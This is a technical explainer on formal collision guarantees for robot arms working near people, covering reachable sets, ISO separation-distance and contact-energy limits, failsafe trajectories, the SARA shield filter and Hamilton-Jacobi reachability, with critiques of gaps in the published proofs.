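# Formal collision guarantees for robots near people, and what becomes of them when the planner chooses its own goals

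## What does a collision guarantee say?

A collision guarantee is a mathematical proof that a robot will not injure the people near it by running into them, given certain assumptions about the robot, its sensors and the people. If the assumptions hold, the conclusion follows with certainty. If one of them fails, the proof is still valid but no longer applies to that robot.

Most factories keep people away from a moving robot with a cage or a light curtain (a row of beams that stops the robot when someone interrupts one). Schepp, Thumm and colleagues, in *SaRA*, call this arrangement safe in principle, but it also means that nobody can hand the robot a part or stand nearby while it moves. A collision guarantee replaces the barrier with a calculation. Many times a second, a computer works out everywhere a person could be by the time the robot has come to rest, and lets the robot continue only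 if it will stay out of all those places.

### What goes into the proof

Nearly all such guarantees have the same form. For every motion a person could make within a stated bound, and for every disturbance within a stated bound, the robot stays out of the failure set, meaning the states that its designer has declared must never occur. In symbols:

x(t) ∉ F for all h ∈ H, all w ∈ W and all t ≥ 0

Here x(t) is the state of the robot and the person at time t, F is the failure set, h is the person's motion, and w is a disturbance, such as a slight error in a motor. H and W contain all the motions and disturbances within the bounds. The robot also has to start somewhere safe.

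The guarantee holds for every movement the person could make while staying under the speed limit, so the computer does not predict what they will do. It holds even if the person is absent-minded or trying to get hit.

If F included all contact, no robot could comply, because anyone can walk up to a parked robot and lean on it. Designers therefore usually limit F to contact with a moving robot, or contact hard enough to hurt.

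*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) lists three inputs to a verification tool: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to check. The tool reports whether the property holds, and if it doesn't, usually gives a counterexample, which is a run of the system that breaks the property. A guarantee thus consists of a model, a specification and a proof connecting them, and any one can be at fault while the other two are fine. The model may assume better brakes than the robot has, the specification may leave out something that matters, or the proof may contain a mistake. A collision proof is a form of verification, which means it only checks the system against its specification. Checking that the specification captures what people want is a separate task that engineers call validation.

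### Sets in place of forecasts

The basic tool in many of these proofs is the reachable set, which contains all the states a robot or person could be in at a particular time, given bounds on how they can move. Their reachable occupancy is all the space their body could fill in those states. If the robot's and the person's reachable occupancies never overlap before the robot stops, the robot cannot touch the person while it is moving. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024) note in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* that the exact reachable set cannot be computed in general. Programs instead compute an over-approximation, a set guaranteed to contain the true one, so the approximation error can only make the robot more cautious.

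One of Schepp and colleagues' methods is simple enough to do by hand. It places a ball around each of the person's joints, with a radius equal to the measurement error plus top speed times elapsed time, then joins neighbouring balls into rounded cylinders that cover the limbs. For a top speed of 1.6 m/s and an error of 5 cm, the ball around a wrist has a radius of 1.01 m after 0.6 s. The arm prevents the wrist from reaching much of that ball, but overestimating its reach doesn't invalidate the proof. Their program computed these regions and compared them with the robot's in less than 100 microseconds, while a standard robot controller updates every 500 to 4,000 microseconds.

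Assuming the worst about a person's movements clearly slows a robot's work. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, simulated an arm that always assumed a person was walking straight at it. Over 15,000 seconds of recorded human movement, the arm averaged 15% of its programmed pace and finished 41 laps of its task. A controller that could swerve finished 994 laps, though it strayed badly from its path. Some of that gap comes from the swerving.

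### When the robot has to brake

Suppose a robot moves at 1 m/s, needs 0.1 s to react and then brakes at 2 m/s². Braking takes 0.5 s, so the robot stops 0.6 s after the sensor reading that triggered the stop. A person walks towards it at 1.6 m/s the whole time.

| Contribution | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Robot moves while reacting | 1 m/s × 0.1 s | 0.10 m |
| Robot moves while braking | (1 m/s)² ÷ (2 × 2 m/s²) | 0.25 m |
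| Person walks until the robot rests | 1.6 m/s × 0.6 s | 0.96 m |
| Error in measured positions | assumed | 0.05 m |
| Smallest safe gap | sum | 1.36 m |

The robot must therefore begin to brake at a gap of 1.36 m or more. This calculation uses the formula for the protective separation distance in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that share space with people. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* gives the formula with one more term, an allowance for expected human reach, which is zero here. The times must be worst-case values, as *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* stresses, so it is not enough for a robot to react in 0.1 s most of the time.

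Most of the distance is what the person covers while the robot stops, so it depends on the robot's stopping time. At half the speed, the same robot stops in 0.35 s, and the distance shrinks to about 0.72 m.

The calculation also runs backwards, from a measured gap to the highest speed that is still safe. Parma and colleagues give the conventional formula:

v_max = √(v_h² + (aT)² + 2a(d − C)) − aT − v_h

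Here d is the gap, v_h the person's speed, a the braking rate, T the reaction time and C the margin for error. The formula limits the robot to exactly 1.0 m/s at a gap of 1.36 m, 0.73 m/s at 1 m and 0.30 m/s at 0.5 m. The limit reaches zero at 0.21 m, because the person can cover 0.16 m before the robot reacts.

Suppose the robot is still moving at 1 m/s when the gap is 1 m. This state is not in the failure set, but a collision is already unavoidable if the person keeps walking and the robot can only brake along its path. They meet about 0.43 s later, with the robot still moving at 0.35 m/s. The theory therefore also uses a safe set, which contains the states from which some control strategy can keep the system out of the failure set. For this robot at full speed, the edge of the safe set is at a gap of 1.36 m, allowing for position error.

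A safety filter keeps the robot inside that edge by checking each proposed action at run time and replacing any that could compromise safety. It leaves all other actions unchanged.

### The two rules in ISO 10218

ISO 10218 is the main international standard for industrial robot safety. The new edition of its second part, which covers complete installations, incorporates most of ISO/TS 15066 (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2025).

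Speed and separation monitoring requires the robot to stop before a person can reach it, and the 1.36 m above is an example. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, compared the old and new editions and found that the distance formula is now in a binding annex. In a typical cell, a laser scanner monitors two zones on the floor. The robot usually runs at full speed while the outer warning zone is empty, slows steadily as someone crosses it, and stops when they enter the inner protective zone (*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, 2026).

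Power and force limiting permits contact if force, pressure or energy stays below injury limits. The new edition of the standard lists limits for 29 regions of the body, with separate values for a body part that the robot clamps and one that can recoil. According to Hartmann and colleagues, whoever installs the robot must now measure the forces and pressures of contact. There are also proofs for power and force limiting, based on the energy of the moving arm.

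For the robot's controller, both rules amount to a cap on speed, and *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) treats them that way. The cap depends on distance under the first rule and on which part of the robot might hit which part of the person under the second. Hartmann and colleagues expect that separation will often remain the better choice for fast work.

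The ISO standard covers only workplaces with restricted public access, where the people near the robot are working adults. It excludes household products, service robots that the public can approach, and the driving hazards of an arm on a mobile base. ISO also avoids the phrase "collaborative robot" because it holds that only an application can be collaborative. For example, the risk in the same kind of job depends on whether the gripper holds a hot metal bolt or a box of paper tissues.

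### Where 1.6 m/s comes from

The person's speed, which contributes more to the 1.36 m than anything else, comes from ISO 13855, a standard for how far from a dangerous machine to place light curtains and similar devices. According to Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, the standard uses two approach speeds, 2.0 m/s for hands and arms and 1.6 m/s for walking. If the higher speed gives a distance above half a metre, the designer may use the lower one, as long as the resulting distance is at least half a metre.

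The assumed human speed matters. At 2.0 m/s, the example robot would need 1.60 m of separation. Schepp and colleagues use 2.0 m/s in their sets, while Thumm and colleagues cite 1.6 m/s for every body part.

In the current edition, ISO (2024) justifies the speeds as "time tested and proven in practical experience". The same passage excludes running, jumping and falling, and the standard protects people aged 14 and over. The speeds seem more like a long-standing convention than a measured maximum.

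American regulation uses the same number, and its origin there is better documented. In *Evaluating the OSHA hand speed constant for stamping press applications*, Garnett, Davis and colleagues trace the 1.6 m/s that the US workplace safety agency uses for metal presses to a 1935 experiment by Löbl. Five men released the levers of a mock press and reached for a target, 79 times in all. The fastest reached 1.58 m/s, which Löbl took as the human maximum. American standards bodies later adopted the figure for robots, according to *Revisiting the OSHA Hand Speed Constant* (2017). The match with the ISO figure may be a coincidence, since that figure is for walking and Löbl timed hands. Either way, the number is an empirical claim about how fast people move, and some people move faster than that.

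### Proof and testing

Schepp and colleagues also tested their system on a real robot arm. A person approached the arm slowly, threw punches at its tip, attempted a headbutt, and picked up a box and set it down beside the arm. The arm stopped in time whenever a collision threatened.

A handful of trials is weak evidence that the robot is safe. Even a thousand independent approaches without a failure would not rule out, at 95% confidence, a failure rate of about 0.3% per approach, which would be terrible for a robot that meets people all day. That calculation also assumes that future people behave like the ones in the test. A proof covers every motion within the bound, including those nobody thought to test.

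A proof cannot check its own assumptions, such as how fast people reach or whether the brakes deliver 2 m/s². These have to be measured. In the punching test, every marker on the person's body stayed inside the predicted sets, which supports the model that the proof relies on. Seshia and colleagues make the more general point that tests chosen with the help of formal methods raise confidence in a system without proving it correct. For robots near people, it seems sensible to test the model and use proofs for the rest of the guarantee.

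### The planner

The description so far leaves out the robot's purpose. The planner, which might be a fixed program, a search algorithm or a neural network, proposes the robot's next action, and the safety filter accepts or replaces it.

Thumm and colleagues built their system this way. An autonomous agent outputs an action, and the software translates it into target positions for the arm. In every control cycle, the filter takes the next small step towards them, adds a complete braking manoeuvre, and tests the two together against everywhere the person could be. If the test succeeds, the robot takes the step. If it fails, the robot carries out the last manoeuvre that passed, called the failsafe trajectory, which it always keeps stored. The test does not depend on why the agent chose the action, so under the same assumptions a planner that acted at random would have the same guarantee, though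 it would get little work done.

In ordinary use, a person gives the planner a goal, such as putting a part in the left-hand tray, and the planner looks for a movement that achieves it. A goal-choosing planner also chooses the goal. Its instruction might be to keep the workbench in order, and it has to work out that the part should go in the tray. The arm may follow exactly the same path in both cases, and the collision check will treat them alike. But in the first case anyone can compare the result with the goal a person set, whereas in the second the goal is one of the planner's outputs, and the formula at the start of the proof does not include it.

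## How can an arm be proved to stop in time, or to touch a person harmlessly?

An arm's plan may cover a whole minute of movement, but within a few seconds a person could be almost anywhere in the room. If a computer had to prove the entire plan safe before the arm moved, the arm would hardly ever move. Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich, which developed much of the theory for robot arms, uses programs that check only the next few milliseconds of movement and a complete stop after them.

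In 2015, Pereira and Althoff described and simulated an early version in *Safety Control of Robots under Computed Torque Control Using Reachable Sets*. Beckert, Pereira and Althoff ran a later version on a real arm in *Online verification of multiple safety criteria for a robot trajectory*. They credit Petti and Fraichard with the idea of verifying short plans.

### A short step and a stop

In each control cycle, the computer goes through four steps:

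1. Take the next short piece of the intended movement, and attach a braking manoeuvre that begins where the piece ends.
2. Compute the space that the arm will sweep until it comes to rest, and all the space that the person could occupy in that time.
3. Check whether the two overlap.
4. If they don't, carry out the short piece and store the new braking manoeuvre. If they do, carry out the braking manoeuvre already in storage.

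The stored manoeuvre is the failsafe trajectory. The computer works on the next piece while the arm executes the current one. Pereira and Althoff treat a late answer as a failed check, so a slow computer makes the arm brake more often but doesn't make it less safe.

Suppose the example robot checks its distance from a person every 4 ms. If the person is walking towards it, the gap shrinks by about 1 cm between checks. The robot needs 1.36 m to stop, so it can keep moving until the next check if the gap is at least 1.37 m. Otherwise it starts to brake.

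An arm can slow down after a failed check without coming to a halt. In Beckert and colleagues' planner, the arm brakes along its planned path, and a matching recovery manoeuvre brings it back up to speed. When a person is close, the check passes and fails in quick succession, so the arm moves at roughly the highest speed that passes. The motion stays smooth because the planner limits how quickly the acceleration can change.

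### Why the guarantee does not run out

Each check covers only a fraction of a second. In Schepp and colleagues' experiments, the arm took 0.187 s to brake on average and 0.528 s at most. The guarantee still lasts indefinitely, which can be proved by a short induction. The claim is that at the start of every cycle, the arm has a stored braking manoeuvre that starts from its current state, brings it to rest, and ensures that it cannot touch anyone while it is moving.

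The claim holds in the first cycle because the arm starts at rest, which counts as safe, and its manoeuvre is to stay put. Now suppose the claim holds in some cycle. If the check on the next piece passes, the arm carries out that piece and still has the newly attached braking manoeuvre stored when it finishes. If the check fails, the arm follows the old manoeuvre, and what remains of it still brings the arm to rest without touching anyone. Either way, the claim holds in the next cycle, and so in every cycle.

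The old manoeuvre is still safe even though the person has moved since the computer verified it, because the computer checked it against everywhere the person could get to without exceeding the assumed speed limit. If the person has moved faster than that, the stored manoeuvre may no longer be safe, and the arm has nothing better to fall back on.

### Capsules around the arm and the person

To check for overlap, the programs enclose both the arm's links and the person's limbs in capsules, which are cylinders with rounded ends. Two capsules overlap exactly when the distance between their centre lines is no more than the sum of their radii, and a computer can check this very quickly.

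An arm link follows a curve, though, and a capsule is straight. Beckert and colleagues deal with this by proving a bound on the curve. If a point's acceleration never exceeds α, then over a time s it strays from the straight line between its start and end by at most

αs²/8

The point strays furthest from the line under constant sideways acceleration, reaching a distance of ½α(s/2)² halfway through the movement. A point that accelerates at up to 5 m/s² for 0.2 s strays by at most 2.5 cm. The program adds this distance to the link's radius and wraps one larger capsule around the link's first and last positions. A capsule has no dents, so if it contains both ends of the link throughout the movement, it also contains everything between them.

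The person is harder to enclose because nobody knows what they will do. Besides the balls that grow at each joint's top speed, Schepp and colleagues use two other bounds:

- **Acceleration:** the ball around a joint moves along with the joint's current velocity, and its radius grows by ½at², where a is the highest acceleration.
- **Reach:** a ball around the shoulder has the length of the outstretched arm as its radius.

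Each of the three bounds contains every position the person could reach, so the arm is safe if it stays clear of any one of them. Which one is tightest depends on the time. For a hand at rest, with limits of 2 m/s and 50 m/s², the acceleration bound extends 4 cm after 0.04 s and the speed bound extends 8 cm, ignoring measurement error. Beyond 0.08 s, the speed bound is smaller.

These limits have to come from measurements of people. Pereira and Althoff, in *Overapproximative Human Arm Occupancy Prediction for Collision Avoidance* (2017), asked 38 people to punch and swing their arms as fast as they could, and fitted a model of the arm to the results. They then tested the model's predictions, up to 50 ms ahead, on a public library of recorded movements. The predictions enclosed all 96 everyday movements, including people stumbling, but missed a few from sport, dance and acrobatics. When they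 halved the speeds and accelerations in the model, it also missed some everyday movements, so the original limits were not excessively cautious.

They also tried a simpler model in which no part of the arm moves faster than 1.6 m/s, the figure from ISO 13855. It failed to enclose some movements in every category, including the everyday ones. This matters because several of the group's own proofs use this figure. The failure may be less serious over a braking time of 0.2 s than over 50 ms, because a hand can't keep up its peak speed for long.

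When Beckert and colleagues required the arm to stop before contact for every movement a person could physically make, the arm could work normally only if the person stood 2 to 3 metres away. As a compromise, they proved that the arm will be at rest before anyone moving at up to 1.6 m/s can touch it, and that it will be below a fixed speed, such as 0.25 m/s, if someone faster reaches it before it stops.

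### A policy that learns by trial and error

The check works for any planner, so *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022) applies it to a policy trained with reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error from rewards. Such a policy moves the arm at random early in training, and without the check it would endanger a person nearby.

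The policy chose new target positions for the joints five times a second, while the safety filter checked the movement 250 times a second, taking about 0.5 ms each time. Checking more often than the policy acts makes the filter much less restrictive. If it could intervene only every 0.2 s, it would have to allow for a person moving at 2 m/s to cover 40 cm before the arm began to brake, but with a check every 4 ms that distance is only 8 mm.

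Policies were trained with and without the filter in a simulator, next to an animated figure replaying a recorded human movement. In a task with random targets, the unfiltered arm hit the figure in about 20% of episodes. The filtered arm never hit it while moving, but about 10% of its episodes ended with the figure walking into the stationary arm, which the guarantee permits. Both arms reached the target about 65% of the time by the end of training.

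In another task, the figure blocked the shortest path to the target. The unfiltered policy collided in almost every episode in the first half of training, and in about a quarter of them later. It never learned to go around the figure, but the filtered policy did, probably because a collision ended the episode and the filter kept episodes going long enough for the policy to find the way.

The proof predicts zero collisions, so finding none is mostly evidence that the code is correct. The figure replayed one recording with small random shifts in position and timing, and the check assumed that the arm follows its commands exactly. The finding that the filter can help training is more interesting, since safety measures usually reduce performance.

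### Letting the arm touch people

If a person and an arm share a table, an arm that has to stop before every possible contact spends a lot of its time waiting. Thumm and colleagues designed SARA shield to let the arm keep moving as long as any contact would be too gentle to injure. It uses the same short steps and failsafe trajectories, with a different test. For every link of the arm, every body part and every short interval until the arm is at rest, at least one of the following has to be true:

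- The link cannot touch the body part.
- The link can touch it but cannot clamp it, and the link's kinetic energy is below the limit for free contact.
- The link might clamp it, and the energy is below the limit for clamping.

If any interval fails, the arm rejects the whole step and carries out the stored manoeuvre instead. The induction works as before, except that the stored manoeuvre now guarantees that the arm won't touch anyone too hard.

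A hand pressed against a table is injured more easily than a free hand because it can't be pushed aside. Thumm and colleagues cite experiments by Kirschner and colleagues in which free contact caused critical skin injuries only at 5 to 20 times the speed that caused them in a clamp. A filter that can't distinguish the two has to treat every contact as a clamp.

SARA shield therefore treats a contact as a clamp unless it can rule this out. For a hand that might get caught between the arm and a table, any of these is enough:

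- The hand cannot reach the table in that interval.
- The gap between the link and the table is always wider than the hand.
- Every point on the link is moving away from the table, or at least not towards it.

It isn't enough to check that the closest point is moving away, because the link might be rotating, with its other end swinging down onto the table. The program instead computes a lower bound on how fast any point in the link's capsule is moving away from the surface:

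v_min = n·v − (r + L)‖n × ω‖

Here n is the direction pointing straight out of the surface, v is the velocity of one end of the link, ω is the link's rate of rotation, and r and L are the radius and length of the capsule. The last term is the most that rotation could subtract. If v_min is at least zero, no point on the link is approaching the surface. The full version subtracts further terms for measurement error and for changes during the interval.

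An arm can also trap a hand between two of its own links. The tests for this are similar, but they use the speed of one link relative to the other and skip pairs that by design cannot close on anything.

These tests miss one case, where a gap is too wide to trap one hand but narrow enough to trap two hands on top of each other. SARA shield handles this by treating body parts that could be touching as a single part with their combined width and the lowest of their clamping limits.

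The widths are 95th-percentile values from a German table of body measurements, so some people are bigger. Thumm and colleagues assume that someone tells the system when a particularly large person is working next to the arm, and that the system has a map of every fixed object a person could get caught against.

### How fast is gentle enough?

The energy limits depend on the body part, the shape of the tool and whether a clamp is possible. They are easier to picture as speeds. At the contact point in one of Thumm and colleagues' experiments, the arm had an effective mass of 4.26 kg, which is the mass that a person would feel when the arm hit them. The speed at which a mass m has energy T is

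v = √(2T/m)

| Contact | Energy limit | Speed at 4.26 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Hand, blunt tool, clamped or free | 0.49 J | 0.48 m/s |
| Hand, edged tool, clamped | 0.02 J | 0.10 m/s |
| Hand, edged tool, free | 0.375 J | 0.42 m/s |
| Hand, wedge-shaped tool, free | 2.0 J | 0.97 m/s |
| Face, blunt tool, clamped or free | 0.11 J | 0.23 m/s |

These speeds are upper bounds. SARA shield counts the energy of all the joint movements that contribute to the link's motion, including energy that isn't directed at the person, so it may slow the arm down further.

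An older rule in ISO 10218 treats contact as safe if the robot stays below 0.25 m/s. At 4.26 kg, a robot moving at that speed has 0.13 J of kinetic energy. The speed is needlessly slow for a blunt tool near someone's hand and slightly too fast for the face, and the energy is more than six times the limit for clamping a hand with an edge. A heavier arm would have more energy at the same speed. A single speed limit can't be right for all these cases, and Thumm and colleagues argue that this one isn't a formal guarantee.

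If the example robot also has an effective mass of 4.26 kg, it carries 2.13 J at 1 m/s, which is above every limit in the table. With a blunt tool, however, it only has to slow to 0.48 m/s before a hand arrives, instead of stopping. Slowing down takes 0.36 s including the reaction time, so the robot can stay at full speed until the gap is about 0.92 m, rather than 1.36 m.

The limits allow a wedge to hit a free hand with four times the energy allowed for a blunt tool, which can't reflect the actual danger. The limits for blunt tools come from the ISO standard and are meant to be cautious, whereas those for sharper shapes mostly come from experiments on when skin gets damaged, which used animal dewclaws in place of human skin. It would be safer to apply the lower limit to both shapes until someone tests them in the same way.

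The right limit also depends on who the robot touches. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) gives the example of a premature baby's head or airway, for which a robot would need separate evidence. It adds that guarantees of safe contact depend on the models of contact and injury behind them. The limit depends just as much on the tool, which becomes a problem when the planner can have the robot pick up a new one.

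### A gap in the energy test

SARA shield computes the energy at the start and end of each interval and compares the larger value with the limit. This is enough if the energy only rises or only falls during the interval, but nothing guarantees that. Part of an arm can speed up briefly while the arm as a whole is braking, and Beckert and colleagues explicitly avoided assuming otherwise in their speed check.

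The error is probably small. If a point on the arm accelerates at no more than a, its speed during an interval of length Δt can exceed the higher of its speeds at the two ends by at most aΔt/2. The controller in Thumm and colleagues' experiments ran at 166.7 Hz, or one cycle every 6 ms. If each interval lasts one cycle and the acceleration is at most 2 m/s², the excess is at most 6 mm/s. An excess of 6 mm/s adds about 2.5% to the energy at 0.48 m/s, and about 13% at the 0.10 m/s limit for an edged clamp. Harder braking or longer intervals would increase the error.

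So the proof of the energy limit has a gap as written, but it is easy to fix. The designer could lower the limits by a small margin, or bound the energy over the whole interval, as the clamping test already does for velocity.

*LARC* (2026) checks clearance over a whole planned arm trajectory as a single interval, and halves any interval where the result is inconclusive. If any part is still inconclusive at the finest level, it does not certify the trajectory. The same approach should work for energy.

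### What the experiments measured

To find out how much work an arm can get done under each method, Thumm and colleagues made 30 three-minute recordings of six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks, driving screws and solving a puzzle, next to a stationary arm. They then simulated how far the arm would have got through its own pick-and-place routine, as a percentage of how far it would have got with no protection. The results below are for a blunt tool.

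| Method | Progress through the routine |
|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the base | 6.8% |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% |
| Stop before any possible contact | 59.2% |
| Slow to 0.25 m/s if anyone is within 0.73 m of the base | 64.5% |
| SARA shield, treating every contact as a clamp | 82.3% |
| Speed limit based on effective mass, assuming a stationary person | 83.4% |
| SARA shield | 92.6% |

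Replacing a fixed zone with reachable sets raises the figure from 6.8% to 59.2% without allowing any contact. Allowing gentle contact raises it to 92.6%. The standard deviation also falls, from 19.7 points for stopping before contact to 6.3 for SARA shield, so SARA shield's performance depends much less on what the person is doing.

Ruling out clamps raises progress with a blunt tool from 82.3% to 92.6%, which is puzzling because the limits for a blunt tool are the same whether or not a clamp is possible. The rule for merged body parts may explain this. If a hand is close to the face, the merged part gets the face's limit of 0.11 J, and the arm has to respect that limit unless it can rule out a clamp.

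The people in these recordings had no moving arm to react to, which could have skewed the comparison. In a test on a real arm, where the person could see it moving, SARA shield reached 93.7% and stopping before contact reached 55.9%, both close to the simulated figures.

To test clamping, the researchers drove the arm into a device that measures force and imitates the stiffness of different body parts. They took five measurements for each combination of four tool shapes and five body parts, 100 in all, and none exceeded its limit. This is good evidence that the arm obeys the limits, but weaker evidence that the limits prevent injuries from sharp tools, because no ISO standard gives a force limit for those. The researchers calculated the force limits from their own energy limits with a formula from the standard.

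In the free-contact tests, the arm hit a pendulum, and the height of the pendulum's swing gave the energy it had received. The tests used masses from 1.1 to 6.1 kg and set SARA shield's energy limit between 0.1 and 0.7 J. The pendulum's energy stayed below the limit every time.

This doesn't show that the arm's own energy was below the limit. Thumm and colleagues write that the arm's energy cannot exceed the pendulum's, but conservation of energy says the opposite: the pendulum can't receive more than the arm had. In a perfectly elastic collision, a pendulum of mass M receives a fraction

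4mM/(m + M)²

of the energy of an arm with effective mass m. At 4.26 kg, that is nearly all of it for a 4.1 kg pendulum, but only 66% for the lightest one. If the two don't bounce apart at all, the pendulum gets no more than a quarter. The measured energies were in fact well below the limit at higher speeds, and the researchers suspect that the contact wasn't elastic.

The pendulum does show that a free object of about this weight, hanging still, receives less energy than the limit, and the energy received is arguably the more relevant quantity for an injury. The lightest pendulum weighed almost twice the standard's figure of 0.6 kg for a hand, but a lighter object would have received a smaller share of the energy.

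### People who move into the arm, and arms that keep pushing

Thumm and colleagues say that SARA shield guarantees safety for "arbitrary human motion". That's true of where the person can go, since the check for possible contact covers any movement at up to 1.6 m/s. But to work out how hard the contact will be, they assume that people don't actively move into hurtful contact, so that the person and the arm never approach each other faster than the arm itself is moving.

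This assumption has a large effect on the collision energy. If the arm is moving at 0.48 m/s, the limit for a blunt tool and a hand, and the hand comes towards it at 1.6 m/s, they meet at 2.08 m/s. The energy available in the collision grows with the square of this speed, so it is about 19 times what it would be for a hand at rest.

The assumption is reasonable for someone who punches the arm on purpose, since they could hurt themselves just as badly on a wall. It's less convincing for someone who reaches quickly for a screwdriver without noticing the arm, and the proof doesn't cover that person. Most other methods that permit contact make the same assumption as SARA shield. It makes the guarantee for contact considerably weaker than the guarantee of stopping before contact.

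The standard sets separate limits for the first half second of contact and for the steady pressure that follows if the person is trapped. A limit on kinetic energy can't rule out excessive steady pressure, because an arm can squeeze very hard without moving. SARA shield relies on a separate scheme to detect the contact and respond. In the clamping tests, the scheme did this within 100 ms using a force sensor at the tip of the arm, but the proof doesn't include it.

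### Predicting the force itself

The group had earlier tried a method that covers both of these cases, at least for hands. Liu and Althoff, in *Online Verification of Impact-Force-Limiting Control for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2021), predicted the force of a collision directly. They modelled the hand as a mass with a spring and a damper for its soft tissue, and controlled the arm so that it behaved like a mass on a spring as well. The force on a free hand is then

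f = k(x_s − x_h) + d(v_s − v_h)

where x_s and v_s are the position and velocity of the skin, x_h and v_h those of the hand behind it, k the stiffness of the tissue and d its damping. For a clamped hand, x_h and v_h are zero.

Before each step, the computer works out every force that could result, given the uncertainty in the model. It assumes that a free hand may be moving towards the arm at up to 2 m/s. The step passes if the peak force stays below 220 N and the steady force on a clamped hand stays below 140 N.

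Finding values for the model's parameters is difficult. Liu and Althoff measured 43 collisions with a free hand and 41 with a clamped one, then chose the smallest uncertainty for which the predicted range contained every measured force. For safety, they clamped only the first author's hand. The resulting model fits that hand and the controller they tested, and someone else's hand may be stiffer. They say the method needs many more tests on more varied people, and new experiments for every other body part.

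They also assume a blunt tool and a person who stays passive after the impact. In their demonstration, the measured forces stayed within the predictions. The arm could run at full speed with a person less than a metre away when cameras tracked the hand, but had to move slowly all the time without that tracking.

Thumm and colleagues see the main drawbacks as the number of measurements needed and the restriction to contact at the tip of the arm. Energy is simpler because the computer can calculate it from the arm alone, but the proof doesn't cover the person's speed or the pressure of sustained clamping. Neither method yet gives a complete guarantee for contact with the whole body.

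### Later developments

Other groups have developed similar methods. According to *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026), Holmes and colleagues computed reachable sets for each joint in advance and combined them while the arm was running, and Michaux and colleagues (2025) extended this to arms whose mass and dynamics are uncertain. The same overview finds that safety methods for arms often use the machine's particular structure, including its ability to brake, instead of general-purpose tools from control theory.

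Some tasks require contact, such as placing a small object in someone's hand. *ContactRL* (2025) trains a policy for this with a reward for low contact force. In tests, the measured forces stayed below 10 N, against a safe limit of 50 N. This isn't a proof, and the paper acknowledges that reinforcement learning offers no formal guarantee. A filter like SARA shield could in principle supply one.

*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) checked the movements of a robot deployed in a factory against SARA shield's limits. The peak energy was 0.295 J, below the limit of 0.49 J for blunt contact with the hand. The analysis left out the head because the robot worked below 1.2 m. To meet the limit for the face as well, the robot would have to slow from 70% of its normal speed to about 43% when people are near. The check covered only particular movements, so it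 would have to be repeated if the planner started to make different ones.

Most of the laboratory experiments tracked people with reflective markers on their bodies, which few workers would accept. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) instead uses cameras and conformal prediction, a statistical technique that produces regions containing the person's joints with a chosen probability. SARA shield can use these regions in place of its usual ones. Because the regions will occasionally miss a joint, the paper also discusses how to bound the rate of dangerous failures per hour, which ISO 13849-1, a standard for safety-related control systems, requires for certification.

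## How does a safe set keep any controller out of trouble?

A failsafe trajectory proves that one manoeuvre, usually braking, will keep the robot safe from its current state. The check fails if braking would come too late, even when swerving would still work. Another family of methods considers every manoeuvre and computes the largest safe set, which contains all the states from which at least one manoeuvre works. *Safety with Agency* (2025) defines this set without reference to the robot's task, so a filter that keeps the robot inside the set works with any controller.

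### A game against the worst possible person

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability finds the largest safe set by treating safety as a two-player game. The robot chooses its accelerations to stay away from the failure set, and the person chooses movements to force a failure. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, give the person the advantage of knowing the robot's action at each instant before choosing a movement. Real people don't react that fast, but they may happen to make the worst possible movement for whatever the robot did, so the guarantee has to cover it.

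Let l(x) be the distance from state x to the failure set, counted as negative inside it. The robot's score is the smallest value that l takes during the game, and the value function V(x) is the score when the game starts from x and both players play perfectly. If V(x) is at least zero, the robot can avoid failure forever, whatever the person does. The states where V is at least zero form the largest safe set, because from any other state the person can force a failure.

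Nobody can try out every pair of strategies, but a computer can work out V one time step at a time:

V(x) = min{ l(x), max_u min_p V(x′) }

Here u is the robot's action, p is the person's movement, and x′ is the state one step later. The value of a state is the smaller of the robot's distance from failure now and the closest it will come to failure later under perfect play. A program starts with V = l, applies the right-hand side to every state, and repeats this until the values stop changing.

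As the time step shrinks to zero, the formula becomes a differential equation, a form of the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation:

min{ l(x) − V(x), max_u min_p ∇V(x)·f(x, u, p) } = 0

The function f is the state's rate of change, and ∇V·f is the resulting rate of change of V. The action that achieves the maximum is the robot's best evasive move, so solving the equation also provides an emergency controller.

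For the example robot, the game is simple enough to solve by hand if there is no reaction delay or sensor error. Let d be the gap, v the robot's speed, b its strongest braking and w the person's top speed. The robot can only speed up or slow down along its path, so its best move is to brake as hard as it can. It stops after v/b seconds, having moved v²/(2b), while the person has walked wv/b. The gap that remains is

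h = d − v²/(2b) − wv/b

The gap shrinks until the robot stops, and contact with a stationary robot doesn't count as a failure. The gap left when the robot stops is therefore the smallest one that matters, and h is the value function. If the robot is moving at 1 m/s and brakes at b = 2 m/s² while the person approaches at w = 1.6 m/s, the robot travels 0.25 m before stopping and the person travels 0.80 m, so the edge of the safe set is at 1.05 m. The earlier figure of 1.36 m also allowed for reaction time and measurement error.

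### Too many states for a grid

For most robots, V is too complicated to work out by hand, so a program computes it at the points of a grid. The number of points grows exponentially with the number of variables in the state. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) describes a fast solver for graphics processors. With four variables and 31 points along each, it solved a pursuit problem in 16 ms, which is fast enough to repeat while a robot is moving. With 51 points along each, it took 0.22 s, too slow for a control loop that runs 30 times a second.

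An arm with seven joints needs at least 14 variables, an angle and a speed for each joint. At 31 points per variable, that makes about 8 × 10²⁰ points, and at the same speed per point the computation would take more than 400,000 years. Weekly and Bayen acknowledge this problem, writing that they "only move the constants".

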